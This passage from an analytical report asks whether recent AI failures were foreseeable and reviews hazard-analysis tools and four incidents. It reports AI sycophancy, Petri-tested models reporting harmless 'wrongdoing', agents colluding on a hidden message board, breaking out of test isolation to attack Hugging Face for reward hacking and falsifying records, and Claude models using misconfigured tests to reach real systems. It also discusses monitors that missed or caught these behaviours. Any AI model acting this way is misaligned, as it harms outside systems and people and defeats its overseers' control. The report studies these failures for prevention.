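Speed was another problem. One participant had developed a new hazard analysis method and tried it at a company. The company liked the thinking it encouraged but found the method too complicated for its schedule. Another participant said the work never ends, because the system has changed by the time a review is complete.

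The interviews can't establish how common any of this is. They lasted 30 minutes each, and the researchers approached 37 people through personal connections and referrals. Two participants wanted to see the questions first to make sure they were allowed to discuss the subject. Companies with the most to hide were probably the least likely to take part, so practice at companies outside the sample may be worse. Practice may also have improved since 2022, now that large developers publish safety frameworks.

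### Language models as scenario writers

A language model could do some of the work that these teams have no time for. It can go through a whole table and suggest harms to people nobody on the team has met. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) built a tool called AHA!, which combines typical AI errors with the people they could affect. It turns each combination into a short story for a language model or paid online workers to complete. The tool produced 4,113 examples of harm for five uses of AI. Together, the model and the workers produced a more varied set than either did alone.

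Nine responsible AI professionals also reviewed the results and found harms they believed they would have missed. AHA! was therefore judged by the number and variety of its ideas and by expert opinion. Someone still has to decide which of the 4,113 harms it listed deserve attention.

Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) is a tool that shows developers news reports about related incidents while they write instructions for a model. It also suggests possible users, bystanders and harms, which the developer can edit. In a study with 42 people who build AI prototypes, those who had used Farsight were better at identifying harms on their own afterwards. This result is more useful than a count of the tool's suggestions because it measures what people learned. But the researchers didn't follow the prototypes to see whether they caused less harm.

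Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT carry out STPA, a hazard analysis method, on an emergency braking system and on a system that manages electricity demand. They judged its work unreliable without human help, but found that it might outperform human experts if the work was carefully divided between it and people. They compared written analyses and did not look at accidents. Models have improved a lot since then, so they are probably more reliable now. How to divide the work still matters, because a model can fill in the table of unsafe control actions but can't know about the order system's 24-hour release unless someone mentions it.

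### RiskLens

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) present *RiskLens*, a tool that starts from past incidents. A user describes a product, and RiskLens picks the five most relevant of 2,034 cases by comparing the wording of the descriptions and eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. A language model then writes scenarios of how each failure might happen in the new product and suggests remedies.

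RiskLens can pick helpful incidents. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, it picked a case in which users of Character AI, a chatbot service, could see other people's private conversations. A simpler program that compared only the wording picked a dispute over which images a company had used to train its image generator. The pharmacy could also learn from the Character AI case, although Character AI is for entertainment and the pharmacy sells medicine.

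Tang and colleagues compared the two programs on 50 products and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judge which incident was more relevant. It chose RiskLens's incident in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86 per cent. However, the researchers had also used GPT-4o's relevance scores to train RiskLens, so the result partly shows that RiskLens learned to pick incidents that GPT-4o rates as relevant. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 per cent of them. This is reassuring, though someone outside the team would have been a better judge.

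They also ran the tool on products launched up to 20 months after its training data ended. GPT-4o preferred the tool's choice for 128 of 150 products, about the same rate as before. This is good evidence that the tool doesn't go out of date quickly, but it doesn't test foresight, because GPT-4o still judged only relevance, not whether the products went on to fail in those ways.

In the user study, 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers, drew a plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens, and revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no control group and that nobody else rated the plans. People who had spent the same hour reading news reports might also have preferred their revised plans.

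The participants' criticisms may be more valuable than their ratings. One pointed out that an incident about missing consent wouldn't apply to a company that already obtains it. Another thought a generated scenario didn't follow from the incident it was based on. The researchers used comments like these to add 13 features, including existing safeguards, vulnerable groups and the way the failure happened. The share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred RiskLens then rose from 86 to 91 per cent. But GPT-4o was also judging by new criteria based on the same comments, so the rise doesn't show how much the features helped.

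RiskLens can find past incidents, but someone who knows the pharmacy's permissions also has to decide whether each one applies. For example, a case in which a chatbot gave away another company's customer records is relevant if the pharmacy's assistant can search every file, and much less relevant if it can open only one.

### Writing the scenario and running it

Some tools also act out their scenarios. Anthropic's tool Petri, for example, starts with a short description of a situation, such as an employee discovering fraud. One model plays the user and makes up the results of any tool calls, a second is the model being tested, and a third grades the conversation. When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it reported results from testing 14 models on 111 such descriptions.

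Some of those results would have been hard to guess. Several models tried to report companies for "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A person listing possible failures might not have thought of this one, or might have dismissed it as silly.

A tool like this measures failures that occur in simulation, which is stronger evidence than a list of things that could go wrong. People still have to choose the starting situations, and a model may detect that it is being tested. At the pharmacy, such a tool could produce hundreds of email threads with outdated doses and record which ones cause the assistant to make an error.

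### Checking lists against later failures

Most of these studies counted ideas, and the rest measured agreement, confidence, perceived relevance or behaviour in a simulation. None checked which failures later happened. Counts can mislead because they depend on how finely people divide their ideas. An analyst who lists "wrong dose of drug A" and "wrong dose of drug B" separately is counted as finding two hazards, but understands the system no better than someone who combines them into one.

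The closest thing to a real check on whether predicted failures occur comes from Martelaro and colleagues' interviews. One participant had worked at a company that paid employees a bonus if a failure they had reported later happened. This rewards accurate warnings, but an employee gets no bonus if the company fixes the problem in time to prevent the failure.

Researchers have difficulty judging a predicted failure that never happens, because the prediction may have been far-fetched, or someone may have read it and prevented the failure. They can learn more by starting with the failures that do occur and counting how many were predicted.

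The pharmacy could do this with its own records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it locks away a copy of its 60 scenarios in January. By December it has had 2 incidents and 18 near misses, and 13 of these 20 events (65 per cent) match a scenario on the list. The analysts can study the other seven to learn what they overlooked. Including near misses is essential because a pharmacy with good safeguards should have too few incidents to learn from.

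Someone who didn't write the scenarios should do the matching, and should require the cause to match as well as the outcome. Otherwise an entry such as "the assistant gets a dose wrong" would count as a correct prediction of almost anything.

A similar test of language models would be fairly easy to run. Tang and colleagues' collection contains 346 incidents recorded up to October 2024 and 1,688 added since then. A researcher could give a model only the earlier incidents, ask it for scenarios about particular products, and compare those scenarios with what later happened to the products. The model would have to be trained before the later incidents, or it might reproduce them from its training data. A team of people who hadn't followed the news could take the same test, though such a team would be harder to find.

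## Were recent AI failures foreseeable?

Once people know that something has happened, they tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, a tendency called *hindsight bias*. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. They rated that ending as more likely than other readers did, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know it.

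Hindsight also makes old warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose that after the pharmacy's customer breaks her hip, an investigator finds that a pharmacist wrote six months earlier that "old emails confuse the assistant". The message looks damning now, but if it was one of 400 complaints staff sent that year, about everything from slow screens to misspelled street names, managers had no obvious reason to start with it.

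A fair test accepts only evidence that existed before the event, such as a published warning, a test result or a dated record. A company's later account can count if it describes evidence of this kind, though outsiders usually have to take the company's word for it. It also helps to ask the same four questions about every case:

1. Did people know about the weakness?
2. Was the use or condition that triggered the failure on record?
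3. Had anyone written a scenario that connected the two to the harm?
4. Did anyone with the power to change the system act on it?

The failure was one of imagination if people knew the contributing factors but hadn't connected them, and a failure to act if somebody had connected them but nobody did enough about it.

### A model that flattered people

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more *sycophantic* (eager to please). OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

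OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o. Its staff had discussed it "for a while", and the company had written in its Model Spec that the model should not be sycophantic. Longterm Wiki's copy of the company's first statement links to a version of the Model Spec dated 11 April 2025, two weeks before the release. Researchers had also known since at least 2023 that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one.

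The trigger was partly on record too. In training, developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each beneficial-looking alone, may together have weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The people most at risk were also publicly visible, because the share of posts about emotional support on Reddit's ChatGPT forum had been growing for almost a year. OpenAI says deeply personal advice wasn't a primary focus at the time.

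Before the release, the company had three main kinds of evidence about how the new version behaved in conversation:

| Check | Result | Could it reveal flattery? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good | Not reliably, because none of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it | Probably not, because people often enjoy flattery |
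| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some felt the model was "slightly off" | Yes, but nobody had told them to look for it |

OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' unease, and now says this was the wrong decision. A larger trial would probably have made things worse, because if users enjoy a failure, asking more of them whether they like the model only makes the developer more confident.

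The testers' warning may look better in hindsight than it was. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and the company doesn't say how often testers had found an update slightly off. If they said this about every update, it was a poor warning. Some testers were also more concerned about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy.

Even so, this was mainly a failure to act. OpenAI had already named the behaviour and discouraged it in writing, so a test for it was easy to think of. Replaying old conversations with the new model, as OpenAI now does before some releases, might also have exposed the problem if the AI judge had been instructed to look for flattery. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let bad behaviour block a release even when users like the model. OpenAI had also researched emotional reliance, but its release tests didn't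 cover that either.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis began stopping at junctions and in traffic lanes. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. had 1,593 stalls of more than two minutes. It also reports that one stall delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, most of it on hold.

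Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops and sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm it is safe to go. This approach had worked in smaller power cuts. That Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but so many asked for confirmation that the requests piled up, and some cars waited where they were.

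Coping with a small power cut is little evidence that the system will cope with a large one, because long queues form only when requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 50, the queue grows by 10 every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an assistant. The Voice of San Francisco reports a similar pattern at Waymo, whose managers told city supervisors that the cars had coped at first but that requests overloaded the system by evening. Stalled cars can then block others, as Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, so clearing them may require moving particular cars first.

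People outside Waymo had described much of this in advance. After ten cars belonging to another company, Cruise, stalled in one neighbourhood in August 2023, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors warned that such cars could congest the streets in a power cut, just when emergency crews needed the streets, according to California Globe. SFCTA's *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023), a presentation to the county's transport authority that October, lists "electricity outages affecting traffic signals" among city officials' concerns about driverless cars in a disaster.

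Other warnings concerned the response. Smith notes that in December 2024 the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (2024), which advised the US transport department, recommended scenario planning and emergency plans. Smith also cites an earlier proposal, written with Matt Wansley, to plan for overwhelmed remote assistants. That proposal matches the accident even better, but Smith doesn't date it, so it can't count as evidence here.

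The hotline had already failed once, on 8 June 2025. According to SFMTA, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting effective help, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. State legislators had noticed the general risk by then. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a California law passed in 2024 requires driverless car companies to let emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds, but gave them until July 2026 to comply.

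The city had warned about the cause and the harm, but not about the queue of requests that connected them. Only Waymo knew how often its cars asked for help and how many people could answer. It told the supervisors in March 2026 that it had 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, out of caution, and was still adjusting them to the size of its fleet when the power failed. If it had kept a scenario register, the fleet's size and the number of assistants would have belonged under "assumptions".

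The stalling of Waymo's cars during the power cut was mostly a failure to act on a scenario that others had written, although Waymo had acted on a smaller version of it. The harm is hard to measure because, as SFMTA acknowledges, the effects of the stalled cars can't easily be separated from those of the power cut. In 96 per cent of the stoppages, the car drove on by itself.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts, trained its hotline staff further and begun to prioritise urgent problems. But at the March hearing it declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond, according to a summary by SFCTA (2026).

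### The break-in at Hugging Face

California alleges in its suit that OpenAI's July 2026 incident was entirely foreseeable. OpenAI's own records support some of that claim. The company was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software, with fewer safeguards than its released products have. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

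Developers have known for at least a decade that AI systems cheat in this way, which they call *reward hacking*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes an old example in which an agent playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect targets and never finished the race.

One condition that encouraged cheating was on record before the attack. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had therefore given very persistent agents tasks that they could probably pass only by cheating.

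There were also direct warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage of an internal service |
| 5 July | Security staff open an incident, then fix the faults they know about and rebuild the service, which also clears the message board |
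| 8 July | With testing under way again, agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |

OpenAI says that the leaders of the 5 July response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They treated the problem as a damaged service and repaired it. In STPA terms, the people who could stop the tests lacked feedback that their colleagues had.

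That explanation comes only from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues focused on the week from 7 July and didn't examine the earlier incidents or how OpenAI had investigated them. METR, where two of the three investigators work, has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

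OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but hadn't run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. This is good evidence that the activity was detectable, but the early July version might have done less well. During the investigation, OpenAI used what it had learned to make a monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour, and it isn't clear how much of that improvement is in the current version.

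### What surprised the experts

The details were much harder to foresee than the general kind of failure. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things that Cotra, one of the investigators, had wrong at the start. Cotra had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, that any notes they left for one another were incidental, and that they wanted to steal the answers. Cotra also hadn't expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to go to such lengths to falsify records of what they had done.

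These wrong guesses are unusually good evidence that the attack was surprising, because Cotra made them after learning that it had happened. Hindsight usually makes an event look obvious, but Cotra, an expert who knew the outcome, still pictured a different chain of events. Someone writing scenarios in June would have known even less.

OpenAI had a related surprise with a model it had trained to work for long periods. During limited internal use, the model showed "novel failures" that existing tests hadn't captured, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. For example, it got around restrictions to finish its tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, strengthened its safeguards and restored some access. It published this account around the time it disclosed the break-in, so it had probably seen the failures before the attack.

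Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, disputes that any of this was unexpected. Mowshowitz wrote this afterwards but cites two much older essays, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) and *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013). Both warn that a capable system may pursue a goal in ways its makers never wanted.

Mowshowitz and OpenAI are partly talking about different things. The essays predicted the general behaviour, and OpenAI's tests missed particular forms of it. A warning that a system may break rules to reach its goal is a good reason to monitor every test, but an engineer wouldn't learn from it that separate agents might use a shared service to organise themselves.

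### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026 and a fourth by 9 September. In each, a Claude model taking a cybersecurity test got into real systems outside the test. The first three happened in a test environment outside Anthropic where someone had left internet access open by mistake, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). (The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident, in which testers had given the model internet access on purpose.)

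The models' instructions said that the systems were simulated and that there was no internet access. When the models saw signs that the systems were real, they may have interpreted those signs to fit the instructions. In one case, the invented target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to this confusing setup and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It had described both faults in reports on earlier models.

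Anthropic also knew that test and training environments often contain mistakes. In April 2026, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems, including misconfigurations, in more than 10 per cent of them. The same month, it began a company-wide security drive and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But in these efforts it overlooked tests of finished models, especially those run by outside organisations.

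Nobody at Anthropic appears to have considered the combination of a reckless model, a false statement about the internet and an open connection. Its security staff were working on attackers and on models that might escape, but these models didn't need to escape because the connection was already open. This accident didn't require elaborate cooperation between agents, as the break-in at Hugging Face did, so an analyst could have found it by asking what would happen if one setting were wrong.

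Anthropic also discovered its failures late. It began to investigate only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident in July. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If three transcripts are bad and a developer reviews 1 in 20, for example, there is an 86 per cent chance that it will miss all three. Anthropic later ran automated monitors over its recent internal tests and found several more misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to harm outside the test environment.

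Anthropic now wants testers to check that the environment is sealed before every test and that each task has a solution. Software monitors the tests as they run and can stop them. The company also asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open, the first sentence is still a valid instruction, but the second is false and gives the model a reason to doubt that what it sees is real.

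### Preventable without being predicted

In their report on the May 2026 meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that many recent AI incidents were "preventable with existing methods". They add that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

The flattering update fits this description well. The conclusion can't apply to the other three cases, because the report leaves out self-driving cars and the meeting took place before the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic became known. The report's summary also doesn't name the incidents it refers to.

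Later evidence still gives the conclusion some support. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it. The rate of attacks fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. Those safeguards existed in July, but OpenAI hadn't applied them to the cybersecurity tests. OpenAI designed the new test around a known incident, so the safeguards might work less well against a new kind of attack.

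An organisation can prevent an accident that nobody has predicted. If a test computer is connected to nothing else, outsiders are safe whether the model on it is cheating, confused or doing something no one has thought of. Cotra's surprise is therefore compatible with the conclusion from Singapore. Bengio and colleagues also call for faster ways to find unknown risks before a release.

### Failures of imagination and failures to act

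| Case | Weakness known? | Trigger on record? | Scenario written? | Acted on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes | Partly | In outline | Not before release |
| Waymo | Yes | Yes, since 2023 | Yes, except for the queue | Only for smaller power cuts |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, but one team's warning didn't reach the right people | Only in general terms | Staff repaired the service and resumed testing |
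| Anthropic | Yes | Partly | No sign of it | Not for outside tests |

The answer to the first question is yes in every case, but this means less than it seems to, because AI systems have so many known weaknesses that an investigator can nearly always find one that fits. The third and fourth columns are more informative. OpenAI's update and Waymo's power cut were mainly failures to act, Anthropic's incidents were mainly failures to imagine what could happen, and the break-in at Hugging Face was a mixture of the two.

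All four cases are failures, so they can't show how often a warning turns out to be right. San Francisco's 2023 presentation also warned about mobile phone outages and software faults that could stop a whole fleet. A fair judgment of the city's foresight would also have to count the warnings that weren't followed by a failure and any that companies quietly acted on. Nobody has published such a count for these companies.

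The two kinds of failure need different remedies. OpenAI's staff had already raised the problem with the flattering update, so the company needed a rule that allowed an unmeasured concern to delay a release. More brainstorming wouldn't have helped. Waymo needed someone to recheck an old safeguard each time the fleet grew. A better search for scenarios might have helped Anthropic, because the one it missed was simple.

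Safeguards that don't depend on a correct prediction are more useful against something like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the people who responded on 5 July wouldn't have had to work out what the message board meant. But a person or monitor would still have had to classify the agents' behaviour as severe, and the team that saw it in May apparently didn't.
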